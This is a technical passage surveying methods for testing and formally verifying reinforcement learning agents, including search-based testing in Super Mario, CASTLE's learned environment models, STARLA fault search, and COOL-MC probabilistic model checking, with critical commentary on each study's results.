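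The minimised Lunar Lander machine scored much lower than the original, although minimising is supposed to preserve behaviour. Danesh and colleagues don't explain the drop. A likely reason is that the algorithm only has to preserve recorded transitions and can fill in the rest of the table arbitrarily. In a random environment, the agent will eventually encounter some of the unrecorded transitions. Atari games with added randomness caused a related problem, because each run passed mostly through states that no other run had reached.

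### Observation and memory in one node

Another approach is to train the agent with a small, discrete memory from the start. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii, 2023) does this for two small problems where the agent cannot see the whole situation. The network chooses a memory state based on the previous memory state and observation, then chooses an action based on the current observation and memory state.

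They recorded 10,000 runs and counted the transitions between pairs of observation and memory state. Each pair became a node, labelled with the agent's action. Unlike a Moore machine, this graph includes the environment's response, so a tester can follow a run from start to finish.

In the first problem, the agent learns at the starting square whether a reward lies to the left or the right, then walks down a corridor where it can no longer see this information. With two memory states, the graph split into two branches, one for each reward location, and both ended at the reward. The graph also showed that when the reward was on the right, the agent wasted a step by staying on the starting square, for a penalty of 0.01.

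In the second problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can listen for the tiger, at a penalty of 0.01, but hears it on the wrong side 15 percent of the time. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 0.1, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 1. According to the graph, the agent opens the opposite door after hearing the tiger on the same side two or more times in a row.

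A tester can check this rule by hand. After two sounds from the same door, the tiger is behind that door with probability 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97 percent, so opening the other door earns about 0.067 on average. Listening once more raises this to about 0.076, even after subtracting the penalty for listening, if the agent responds to a conflicting sound by listening until one door leads by two sounds. An agent that opened a door after exactly two matching sounds would therefore act slightly too early.

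This check is possible because these problems have a few observations and at most ten memory states. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous or high-dimensional memory would be much harder to estimate and explain.

### Checking the predictions of a planning agent

Some agents build their own graph before each move, a search tree of the available actions and their predicted results. If the agent learned its model of the environment, those predictions can be wrong. Such errors show where the agent has misjudged its environment, unlike errors in a policy graph, which arise when the tester misunderstands the agent.

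In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) developed a way to search these trees for errors. They adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software in which a tester writes general rules and a program applies them to many cases. Their agent played Tug-of-War, a two-lane strategy game. Players buy buildings that produce troops, which march toward the enemy's bases, and the first to destroy a base wins.

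The agent looks two moves ahead using three learned components. One predicts the game state 30 seconds later, another selects promising actions, and the third estimates the probability of winning. The predicted states consist of readable quantities, such as the health of each base and the number of troops in each part of a lane.

A tester writes a rule that describes something impossible or very unlikely, and the program finds every prediction that matches it. A rule can concern a single state, a change between two states, or a symmetry of the game, since swapping the two lanes should swap the predictions. To test symmetry, the program alters recorded states and runs the agent's model on them, so the tests can include situations that never came up in play.

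The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against a range of other learned agents. Its developers examined one game it lost, in which it made 29 decisions and predicted 103,520 transitions.

| Impossible prediction | Violations | When they occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An "immortal" soldier appears with no building to produce it | 663 | three decisions, mostly the last |
| The enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 | all but the first two decisions, or nearly so |
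| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | five decisions |
| An enemy base loses health with no troops to attack it | 6,311 | the first five decisions |

About a quarter of the predicted transitions broke the rule that the enemy's top base cannot gain health. This problem was not apparent from the agent's high win rate. The developers suspected that the agent had too little experience with immortals, which it rarely bought. The predictions broke a similar rule for a cheaper and more common type of soldier only twice.

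These counts cover bad predictions, many of which concern actions the agent never took. Lam and colleagues don't show that any of these predictions changed a decision or caused the defeat. A tester could check by correcting a prediction, repeating the search and seeing whether the agent chooses a different action.

Lam and colleagues also asked seven graduate students, who had studied reinforcement learning but had never seen the game, to write rules. In a two-hour session that began with a 30-minute tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described situations that deserved a closer look, and 16 were wrong. About two thirds of the usable rules were not variations on examples the students had seen. Some of them showed that the agent predicted a chance of winning after it had already lost.

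So people can quickly learn to write valid rules, and the rules reveal errors that don't show up in a win rate. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the students would have found as many errors by watching games or browsing the trees without rules. No one retrained the agent to see whether fixing the errors improved its play.

The method works only if the predicted states are readable. Lam and colleagues exclude agents such as MuZero, which also plans with a learned model but represents future states as lists of numbers with no known meaning. A tester can't write a rule about the health of a base without knowing which of those numbers, if any, represent it.

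## Transition models used to generate tests

The graphs in the earlier sections mostly describe what an agent did in recorded play. A tester can also use a transition model to choose situations worth testing. A program steers the environment into one of them, and the agent takes over from there. The test result depends on what the agent then does in the environment, so an error in the model matters less than it would in an explanation. The error can waste a test or leave a weakness untested, but it can't make a safe run count as a crash.

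The model mainly has to capture the environment's response, P(s'|s, a). During the test, the agent supplies its own choices.

### Starting the agent next to failure

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, tested deep Q-networks that had learned to play Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a level full of gaps and enemies. Their method has four steps:

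1. A search program looks for one sequence of actions that completes the level, called the reference trace. Along the way it finds the places where a wrong move leads to certain failure.
2. The tester starts the agent at or near those places and counts how often it fails.
3. A fuzzer alters the reference trace to produce a varied set of other successful action sequences.
4. The tester starts the agent at points along those sequences and compares its reward with theirs.

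The first step uses two definitions. A state is bad if every policy leads from it to an unsafe state with probability 1, as when Mario is in the air above a wide gap with too little speed to cross it. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

The search is depth-first, so it follows one line of play as far as it can and, after a failure, backs up to the last state with an untried action. In an example from the paper, the search goes from s0 to s1 and then enters a dead-end branch of four states. It returns to s1, tries another action and reaches s6 and s7. From s7 it enters a second dead end, returns to s7, and then reaches the goal at s10. The reference trace is s0, s1, s6, s7, s10. The boundary states are s1 and s7, because the search backed up to them.

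If the environment is random, the search repeats each action to see its different outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c, it needs

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22. Tappler and colleagues describe the result as 90 percent confidence that the search visits any reachable state, but the formula covers only one outcome of one action. If the environment has ten such outcomes, each with its own action, the search will see all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

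The search also never re-enters a state it has already visited, which can put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the robot in the slippery corridor slides from C to the edge E during the search, and its only action at E is to step back. Stepping back leads to C, which the search has already visited, so the search treats E as a dead end and marks C as the boundary state. But E is not bad by the definition, because the robot usually gets away from it, so E is the true boundary state. This mistake should be rare in Mario, where the search used only two actions, running and jumping to the right, and so had little chance of returning to an earlier state.

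### What the Mario tests found

In a safety test, a program replays the reference trace up to a chosen point and then hands control to the agent for 40 steps. The test fails if Mario loses a life in that time. Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times and used three sets of starting points:

- The simple suite uses the boundary states.
- The interval suite adds states slightly earlier or later on the reference trace.
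- The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from each boundary state and forces every possible sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. With five actions and k = 2, this makes 25 tests per boundary state.

The simple and interval suites stay on the reference trace to avoid placing the agent in a state from which any policy would fail, since such a failure reveals nothing about the agent's own policy. The action-coverage suite lacks this safeguard. It discards a test if the forced actions themselves consistently end the run, but a forced jump could also leave Mario in the air with no way to avoid a fall. The agent would then fail a test that no policy could pass.

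*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* compares agents with different sets of actions. After 80,000 games of training, an agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10 percent of the simple suite, while the agent with the most actions failed about 38 percent. Every agent had failures in every suite. The agent with the most actions did best at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training. The interval suite also produced failures near boundary states where the simple suite had produced none.

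These percentages apply to games that start where the tests begin. The agent's own policy may rarely take it to those places, so the percentages are not its chance of dying in an ordinary game. The robot in the corridor likewise falls into the pit far more often when it starts at E than when it starts at S. The failures show where the policy is weak, but to estimate the risk in use, a tester also needs the probability that the agent reaches those places by itself.

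The fuzzer for the performance tests starts from the reference trace and produces 50 generations of 50 action sequences. It makes most of them by inserting, removing, changing or appending actions, and about a quarter by joining parts of two sequences. Each sequence receives a fitness score:

F = 2 × (new states reached) + 1.5 × (reward gained) + 1 × (penalties avoided)

The program scales each term to at most 1. Fitter sequences are more likely to become parents, and the fittest sequence of each generation goes into the test set. The published formula for new states has its subtraction reversed, so it counts old states that the sequence missed.

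The program then replays the first 20 steps of a randomly chosen sequence, later the first 40, and so on, and lets the agent finish from there. After 20,000 games of training, no agent came close to the rewards of the fuzzed sequences. After 80,000, only the agent limited to running and jumping right beat them from the early starting points. An agent that falls short is missing rewards, since a fixed list of actions earned more on average from the same points, but one that beats the sequences may still be far from the best possible play.

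Agents with higher rewards usually failed fewer safety tests, with a correlation of −0.7 across several stages of training. But among the agents trained for 20,000 games, the safest earned the least, so a tester can't rely on reward to measure safety.

The search took a few minutes and the fuzzing a few hours on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues later used data from such tests to repair the policies (*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*).

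### CASTLE

The Mario search maps one route and the dangers beside it, so a tester who wants to steer an agent elsewhere needs a broader model. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) introduced CASTLE, which learns an MDP from recorded runs in environments whose states are lists of continuous values. Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), gives a fuller account.

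CASTLE starts with 2,500 runs of a trained agent. It shortens the list of numbers that describes each state, ideally keeping what the agent needs to choose its action. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can do this automatically by finding the combinations of numbers that best separate states by the action the agent took. Alternatively, a person can choose the features and check that a small decision tree can still predict the agent's action from them. K-means then groups the shortened states into clusters, and CASTLE adds labels for the start, the goal and failure.

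The recordings are now sequences of labels and actions. A passive automata-learning algorithm, which learns a state machine from fixed recordings, turns them into an MDP. CASTLE uses IOALERGIA for this. IOALERGIA first arranges the runs as a tree, in which runs that begin with the same steps share a branch, and counts how many runs follow each edge. It then merges nodes if statistical tests find no difference in what follows them.

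Suppose that 100 runs pass through each of nodes A, B and C and take the same action there. Of these runs, 60 from A, 55 from B and 20 from C reach cluster 5 next. The algorithm would merge A with B if the rest of their futures also matched, but it would keep C separate.

Two nodes can therefore stay separate even if they belong to the same cluster, which lets the model keep some of the history that a plain count of transitions between clusters would lose. In Mountain Car, 16 clusters typically gave a model of 28 to 52 states. With only a few runs through each node, however, the statistical test will often miss a real difference and merge nodes that should stay apart.

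### Sampling guided by model checking

CASTLE then tries to improve the model by using it to collect new runs. A model checker calculates which action in each state gives the highest probability of reaching the goal. The program takes these actions in the real environment, adds the new runs to the recordings and learns the model again. In most experiments it did this 25 times, with 50 new runs each time.

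The real environment doesn't always move to a state the model predicts, so the program keeps up to four candidates for its current position in the model. It gives more weight to candidates whose clusters lie close to the real state, and samples its next action according to these weights.

CASTLE was tested on four standard control problems. One is Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing the end of a two-link pendulum up to a target height.

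| Environment | How the features were chosen | States in the model | Reward of the best policy | Goal reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | by hand | 472 | −113 ± 41 | 42% |
| Acrobot | LDA | 482 | −156 ± 63 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | by hand | 1,122 | 213 ± 80 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | LDA | 1,100 | 103 ± 138 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | original features kept | 363 | −136 ± 28 | 42% |
| CartPole | original features kept | 213 | 195 ± 18 | 88% |

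The initial recordings contained between 210,000 and 560,000 different states, so the models are very compact. The success rates depend on how strictly the researchers defined the goal. In Acrobot, the policies had 100 steps to reach the target height. When allowed 130 steps, they succeeded in 82 percent of runs with hand-picked features and 35 percent with LDA. The 42 percent for Mountain Car probably also refers to a stricter goal than reaching the hilltop within the 200-step limit. Otherwise, successful runs would have to average about 48 steps to produce a reward of −136, but the deep agent needed about 110.

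In Lunar Lander, the policy with hand-picked features earned more reward than two of three deep agents and nearly as much as the third. However, its average of 213 was well below the 280 and 283 averaged by two deep agents that Muškardin used on the same task in a later experiment. The policy with LDA features landed in only 35 percent of runs. The researchers report that neither policy crashed and that both hovered near the landing site when they failed to land. The model checker had optimised the policies for the chance of eventually reaching the goal, not for reward.

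In Mountain Car, the deep agent also did better, scoring −110 against CASTLE's −136. CASTLE used about 490,000 environment steps, which the researchers compare with the million used to train the deep agent. But 300,000 of CASTLE's steps were recordings of that agent, so a tester without a trained agent would need the million training steps as well. This matters little for testing, where the trained agent already exists.

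The model is accurate enough to guide a policy that lands a spacecraft in 81 percent of runs. A policy can succeed with an approximate model, so this result does not show that the edge probabilities are correct. This level of accuracy may still be enough for generating tests.

### Comparing two agents from the same place

When an agent fails from a difficult position, it may have made a mistake, or failure may have been unavoidable. A tester can investigate this by starting a second agent from the same position. If the second agent fails less often, at least some of the first agent's failures were probably avoidable. The 2024 peer-reviewed version of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* applied this idea, called differential testing, to pairs of deep agents.

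The procedure Muškardin describes first ranks the clusters by importance. For each state met in 1,000 runs of a deep Q-network, it computes the difference between the highest and lowest action values, as CAPS did to mark critical states, and then sums these differences within each cluster. A cluster ranks high if the agent visits it often and the choice of action there seems to matter.

For each of the ten most important clusters, CASTLE refines its model with that cluster as the goal, using at most six rounds of 100 runs. The resulting policy steers the environment into the cluster, and then one of the two agents takes over until the run ends, with the agents alternating between runs. If the steering policy never reaches the cluster, the test is inconclusive and counts against neither agent.

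Testing stops after 8,000 runs per cluster, or earlier if a two-sided Fisher's exact test finds a difference at the 0.05 level. The test calculates the probability of a split of failures at least as uneven as the observed one if both agents had the same failure rate. If one agent fails once in 20 runs and the other eight times in 20, this probability is about 2 percent, which is significant. With three failures against six, it is about 45 percent.

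The researchers compared a deep Q-network with an agent trained by PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Environment | Average reward, deep Q-network | Average reward, PPO | Clusters with a significant difference | Agent that failed more in those clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | 280 ± 13 | 283 ± 14 | 8 of 10 | PPO |
| CartPole | 200 ± 0 | 200 ± 0 | 6 of 10 | deep Q-network |

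A tester who looked only at average rewards would have considered the agents in each pair equally good. In CartPole, both had perfect scores.

The procedure checks for significance repeatedly and stops at the first positive result, so it would report a false difference between two equally good agents in a given cluster considerably more than 5 percent of the time. Still, all eight differences in Lunar Lander favoured the same agent. If the differences were independent and equally likely to favour either agent, the probability of this would be under 1 percent, and about 3 percent for the six in CartPole. The clusters are not fully independent, but chance alone is a poor explanation for the Lunar Lander result.

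In the CartPole experiment, Muškardin checked that each agent reaches the tested clusters in its own runs, where both agents kept the pole up every time. Yet they sometimes failed after the steering policy had brought them to the same clusters. Those clusters must also contain states that the agents seldom or never reach by themselves, such as ones with the pole moving faster, and the steering policy must have led the agents into them. The tests therefore measure how well the agents recover from unfamiliar situations, not how often they fail in normal use.

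Ten clusters also make up at most 2 percent of the map's clusters in Lunar Lander and 8 percent in CartPole, but a tester can at least state this coverage and see what it leaves out. Another possible measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. Tappler and Lorber, in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, cite evidence that raising it does not always help and can be harmful.

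CASTLE works only with discrete actions, such as firing one of several engines. An agent with continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, would need a different way to shorten the state.

### Breeding faulty runs with STARLA

A tester can also search directly for runs that end in a fault, instead of steering toward chosen places. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) introduces STARLA, which does this for deep Q-networks. STARLA groups states by the network's action values.

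Two states belong to the same abstract state if, for every action, the action's values in the two states fall in the same interval. With intervals one unit wide, a state where "left" is worth 4.2 and "right" is worth 7.9 joins a state with values of 4.6 and 7.3, but not one with 4.6 and 6.8. The tester needs no predicates or hand-made features. As with Abstract Policy Graphs, though, equal values don't guarantee similar futures.

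A classifier learns from recorded runs which abstract states tend to appear in faulty ones, and estimates the probability that a new run is faulty. Most runs of a good agent end well, so without this estimate the search would have little basis for choosing among them. A genetic algorithm then produces new candidates from the existing runs and favours those with a low reward or a high predicted probability of a fault. It can alter a state within a run, or join the start of one run to the end of another where both pass through the same abstract state.

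A joined run may be impossible, because its two halves meet at states that are similar only in the network's representation. The tester has to replay the run in the environment before counting it as a fault. The method uses abstract states to join runs and doesn't depend on accurate edge probabilities.

Zolfagharian and colleagues report that STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing on two standard problems, including CartPole. This shows that the guidance has some value. But random testing makes no use of earlier results, so the comparison can't show whether the abstract states did better than simpler guidance would have.

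The search results also yielded rules that describe when an agent fails. These rules are more useful to an operator than a count of failures because they show which situations to avoid or retrain for.

### Is SMARLA black-box?

The same group later built a safety monitor, *SMARLA* (2023), which also uses state abstraction. During a run, it estimates how likely the agent is to violate a safety requirement, and it could predict violations about halfway through. An operator can have the monitor intervene as soon as the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is above a danger level, or only once the whole interval is. Waiting for the whole interval causes fewer false alarms but gives a later warning.

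SMARLA's developers call it black-box because it needs neither the network's internals nor its training data, but it does read the agent's action values. The label fits if those values count as output. A deep Q-network does compute them last, and the program then picks the action with the highest value, but an operator usually sees only the chosen action. Casper and colleagues class sampling probabilities as gray-box information, and action values are the closest equivalent for a deep Q-network. By their definition, SMARLA, STARLA and CASTLE's ranking of clusters are all gray-box, although CASTLE's later tests need no access to either agent's internals.

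### Does the model earn its cost?

Black-box methods can also guide their choice of tests. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer from 2022, alters starting situations and keeps those that lower the agent's reward or lead to an unfamiliar sequence of states. In 12 hours it found more than 80 crash-causing sequences for each model tested. AIProbe, from 2025, also treats the agent as a black box, but runs a separate planner on each test task. It counts a failure against the agent only if the planner succeeded, which screens out unavoidable failures without a second trained agent.

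*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Delta, which first runs a black-box fuzzer called CureFuzz to look for crashes. It records every step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A tester could build a transition graph by counting these records, but Delta uses them to train a second agent, the challenger. Delta then starts the challenger and the agent under test from the same situations and reports a problem whenever the challenger earns more reward.

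Delta also tracks which situations it has already explored. It keeps one network with fixed random weights and trains a second to copy the first one's output on the states that the tests reach. If the two outputs still differ on a state, the tests probably haven't reached it before. The two networks serve as a coverage map without nodes or edges, but a person can't read it.

In five control environments, Delta reported an average of 2,518 such problems each, 50.2 percent more than the methods that He and colleagues compared it with. The count includes any gain in reward, however small, and many of the starting situations may expose the same flaw. He and colleagues also argue that an agent is near-optimal if the challenger fails to beat it, but that doesn't follow, because the challenger might be weak. Delta assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic, whereas CASTLE is built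 for random environments.

These totals can't be ranked against the results of the model-based methods. The Mario tests measured the share of tests failed from chosen positions, CASTLE counted clusters where two agents differ, and STARLA counted faulty runs. Muškardin declined to compare CASTLE with STARLA because STARLA tries to maximise the number of failures while CASTLE covers important regions, and they define failure differently in CartPole. Neither the Mario study nor the CASTLE experiments include a black-box fuzzer for comparison, so they provide no direct evidence that a transition model finds more faults than MDPFuzz, AIProbe or Delta would with the same budget.

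A rough calculation shows when a model could pay for itself. For Lunar Lander, CASTLE used 3,750 runs to learn its model, 1,000 to rank the clusters and up to 6,000 to learn how to reach ten of them. That is up to 10,750 runs before the first test. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction f of ordinary runs and a fraction g of runs that start near it, and the model costs M runs. The average number of runs before the first failure is then

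1/f without the model, and M + 1/g with it

The robot in the corridor falls once in 41 runs from S and once in eight from E. Finding the fault therefore takes an average of 41 runs without a model and M + 8 with one, where M is the number of runs used to build the model. If the aim is just to find the fault, a model that takes more than 33 runs to build is a waste. But if the fault appears once in 100,000 ordinary runs and once in ten runs from nearby, a model that takes 10,750 runs cuts the average from 100,000 to 10,760.

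This calculation assumes that the model leads the tester to the fault. A fault that rare in ordinary runs will usually be missing from the recordings too, so the model has to extend beyond them, as the Mario search and CASTLE's extra sampling try to do. The calculation also overstates the model's advantage, because a good fuzzer should need fewer runs than random testing.

A fair comparison would have to test every method on the same agents with the same definition of failure. Researchers would also need to include the runs used to build the model in the budget and group failures by cause, so that 50 falls into one pit count as one fault. CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot would be a practical place to start because they appear in the experiments on both CASTLE and Delta.

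## Exact Markov chains computed from a known environment

CASTLE had to learn its model of the environment from recorded runs. Gross, Jansen and colleagues built COOL-MC for cases where the tester already has a complete MDP of the environment and only the policy is opaque.

### Building the chain

The tester writes the environment model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. Each command gives a condition on the state, an action available when the condition holds, and the possible results with their probabilities. COOL-MC then builds the graph:

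1. It gives the initial state to the network and reads off the selected action.
2. It looks up that action's possible next states in the model and adds them to the graph with their probabilities.
3. It does the same for each new state, skipping any it has already processed.
4. It stops when no new state appears.

If the network picks a0 in state 0 of the toy MDP with states 0 to 3, COOL-MC adds edges from state 0 to state 1 (probability 0.7) and the goal (0.3), then from state 1 to the goal (0.8) and "empty" (0.2). It never adds the edges for a1, because the network doesn't choose that action. With only one action left per state, the graph is a Markov chain. Storm, a separate model-checking program, solves the same kind of equations as for the robot beside the pit and gives a 14 percent risk of "empty", which matches the earlier result for an agent that always picks a0.

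The tester states requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P≤0.15(◊ empty) requires the probability of ever reaching "empty" to be at most 15 percent. The "until" operator, U, adds a condition that must hold until the target state is reached, so P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires a robot to reach its goal without a collision at least 99 percent of the time.

COOL-MC stops expanding the chain at states where the requirement is already decided, so the size of the chain depends on the requirement. In the bridge maintenance study, Gross trained a network to schedule repairs for three bridges over 20 years. The chain for "a bridge fails" had 27,856 states, while the chain for "a bridge is in poor condition" had 5,174.

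A network can also select an unavailable action, such as a repair that the budget doesn't cover, in which case COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to the network together with this rule, and an operator who handled invalid actions differently would be running an unverified agent.

### What "exact" covers

The chain is computed rather than estimated from the agent's runs, so the answer has no sampling error, only a small numerical error from Storm. This is most useful for rare events. Gross found that the bridge policy had about a 1.2 in a million chance of ever using up its budget. Simulation would take about 855,000 runs, on average, to show this happening once.

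The answer is exact only for the model as written. Suppose the tester of the toy agent knows only that the chance of going from state 1 to "empty" is between 0.15 and 0.25. The overall risk is then between 10.5 and 17.5 percent, so the tester can't tell whether the agent meets a 15 percent limit. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that Storm supports models with such ranges, called interval MDPs.

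Gross constructed many of the bridges' deterioration rates artificially, so the results don't describe real bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) estimates its model's transition probabilities from about 17,000 hospital records of patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Storm adds no sampling error, but it can't remove the error already in the model.

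The answer also covers only the task the tester specified. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small networks that drive a taxi. All six networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, the probability of success was 1 for four of them and 0 for the other two. Those two failed in states after the second job, which the chain for two jobs does not contain.

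COOL-MC uses one action per state, so the policy must depend only on the current state. This rules out recurrent networks like those that Koul and colleagues converted, unless the tester adds the relevant history to the state, which makes the model larger. If a taxi's action depended on which of four places it had visited last, the model could need four times as many states.

### How large the chain can get

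Gross, Jansen and colleagues measured the size and running time of their 2022 benchmarks on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the collision task, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Environment | States: full model | Chain | Transitions: full model | Chain | Time to build | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 | 0.25 s | about 0 s |
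| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 4.8 s | about 0 s |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 s | about 0 s |
| James Bond, simplified | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3.2 million | 1.1 million | 33 min | 0.28 s |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 119 million | 29 million | 52 min | 3.8 min |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 212 million | 52 million | 65 min | 5.2 min |
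| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 360 million | 89 million | 110 min | failed |

Storm ran out of memory on the full model of the 10 × 10 grid but could check the chain. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC still built the chain, but the check failed.

How much smaller the chain is than the full model depends on the task. The taxi policy keeps to a few routes, so its chain leaves out 97 percent of the states. The chain for the collision task leaves out almost none. A 10 × 10 grid has 100 cells for each of three objects, which gives 100³, or 1,000,000, arrangements. The chain has exactly that many states, so the policy rules out no arrangement. It does reduce the agent's four possible actions to one, which leaves about a quarter of the transitions.

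Building the Markov chain takes much longer than checking it, because COOL-MC has to run the network in every state. For the James Bond benchmark, checking took a fraction of a second but building took 33 minutes, even though the benchmark replaces the Atari screen with an image of 3 × 6 pixels.

Later applications have not raised these limits. The full bridge model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The largest chain for the original policy has 27,856 states and took under a minute to build and check. The largest taxi model in the weight-writing study has 16,496 states.

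### What the checks found

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee, but it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The trained network falls into the water with probability 0.18. Storm calculates that no policy can reach the frisbee with probability above 0.822, so the network is about as good as possible.

The same comparison showed that a bridge fails with probability 3.55 percent under the trained network, whereas the best possible policy would avoid failure entirely. The comparison requires checking the full model, so it can't be done for environments where only the chain fits in memory.

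A tester can also change the network's inputs, rebuild the chain and check it again. When Gross altered the year so that the bridge network always received a date in the last four years of the plan, the failure probability rose to 7.5 percent. This suggests that the network neglects repairs near the end, when a later collapse would no longer affect its reward. Rounding the condition of bridge 1 to three levels made almost no difference, although a gradient-based ranking had placed it as the most influential of the three bridge conditions. Small changes in this input may alter the network's output without affecting safety.

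For sepsis, the trained policy achieved a survival probability of 87.51 percent, the highest possible in the model (the lowest is 63.3 percent). Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time and found that it relied mainly on the fluid dose given over the previous four hours. The network may have learned to base each dose on the last one and make little use of the patient's condition. The check can't determine whether this is a fault, because the policy is optimal in the model and the concern is about patients the model doesn't represent.

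### Correlated neurons

A chain describes what a policy does but not how the network selects its actions, so two networks could share a chain and still work differently inside. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) calls policies with identical chains "observationally indistinguishable".

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) combine COOL-MC with a second kind of graph to study the network itself. They build the chain for a requirement and label its states by that requirement, or divide them further, for example into critical and non-critical states. They then run the network on each labelled set and record how active every neuron is.

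In the resulting co-activation graph, each node is a neuron and each edge is weighted by the correlation between two neurons' activations. Gross and Spieker rank the neurons by PageRank, a measure originally developed for web pages:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ w_ij PR(j) / D(j), summed over the neighbours j of neuron i

Here w_ij is the correlation between neurons i and j, D(j) is the sum of j's correlations, N is the number of neurons, and d is usually 0.85. A neuron scores highly if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons. A second algorithm, Louvain, divides the graph into communities of closely correlated neurons. Modularity measures how much denser the links are within communities than between them, and has a maximum of 1.

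Gross and Spieker compared labelled sets for a taxi and a cleaning robot. They counted a taxi state as critical if the network's highest and lowest action values differed by at least 100.

| Sets compared | States | Layer of top-ranked neuron | Modularity | Overlap of communities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi: finishing one job; two jobs | 12; 206 | 1; 3 | 0.29; 0.25 | 97% |
| Taxi: critical; non-critical | 22; 184 | 4; 3 | 0.25; 0.23 | 93% |
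| Robot: running out of energy; changing rooms wrongly | not reported | not reported | 0.37; 0.35 | 95% |

The high overlap suggests that the network uses largely the same neurons in every case. The differences in modularity are small, and Gross and Spieker do not estimate how much modularity would vary by chance.

The ranking mostly identifies correlated neurons. The PageRank formula doesn't use the chosen action, so a neuron that determined the action alone could score low, while a group of redundant neurons could all score high. The set of 12 states is also very small. Across 12 states, the correlation between two unrelated neurons exceeds 0.58 in absolute value about one time in twenty. A layer of 512 neurons, the size used for the cleaning robot, contains 130,816 pairs, so about 6,500 of them would exceed that threshold by chance even if no neurons were related.

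Gross and Spieker tested the ranking of the input features by cutting the connections from the top-ranked inputs and checking the policy again. For two jobs, the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest, and cutting their connections reduced the probability of finishing both jobs from 1 to 0.25. They interpret this as the taxi choosing one of four destinations at random. For one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, the horizontal coordinate of the destination and the number of completed jobs, and cutting their connections reduced the probability of finishing the job to zero.

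This is better evidence, because it shows that the policy needs those inputs. It doesn't show that the ranking found the most important ones, since Gross and Spieker report no comparison with low-ranked inputs, and cutting those might have hurt performance as much. Cutting an input also has the same effect as setting it to zero, so the taxi may have failed because its fuel gauge always read empty.

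The ranking for one job is also odd. The first passenger's destination is fixed, and the number of completed jobs stays at zero until the job ends. An input that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything, so the high ranks of these two inputs may come from the last of the 12 states or from how the software handles undefined correlations.

A more direct test would be to disable a high-ranked hidden neuron, rebuild the chain and see which requirements fail. Gross proposes this test but has not yet run it. It would use networks written by a language model, along with the model's notes on what each neuron is meant to do. Until someone runs such a test, co-activation graphs can help researchers decide where to look in the network, but they don't explain its decisions.

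### Language models and random choices

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends exact checking to language models used as agents. One program turns each state into a prompt, and another turns the model's answer into an action. COOL-MC then builds the chain as before.

They tested five small open models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In Frozen Lake, four of them fell into the water with probability 0.96 or higher. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it never reached the frisbee either. A safety requirement alone would have ranked it first, ahead of the trained network, which fell in with probability 0.18. Mistral's chain had only four states, and even the shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven. The chain's four states and ten transitions are what an agent would produce if it always chose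 "up" and slid back and forth along the top row.

Running time was a much tighter limit than memory. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours to build a chain of 17 states and hit the five-hour time limit in the stock market task. The trained network needed less than a second for each task.

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. Their results therefore apply to one fixed version of each agent. Ordinary sampling would require a chain that also includes the agent's action probabilities, like the one in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025).

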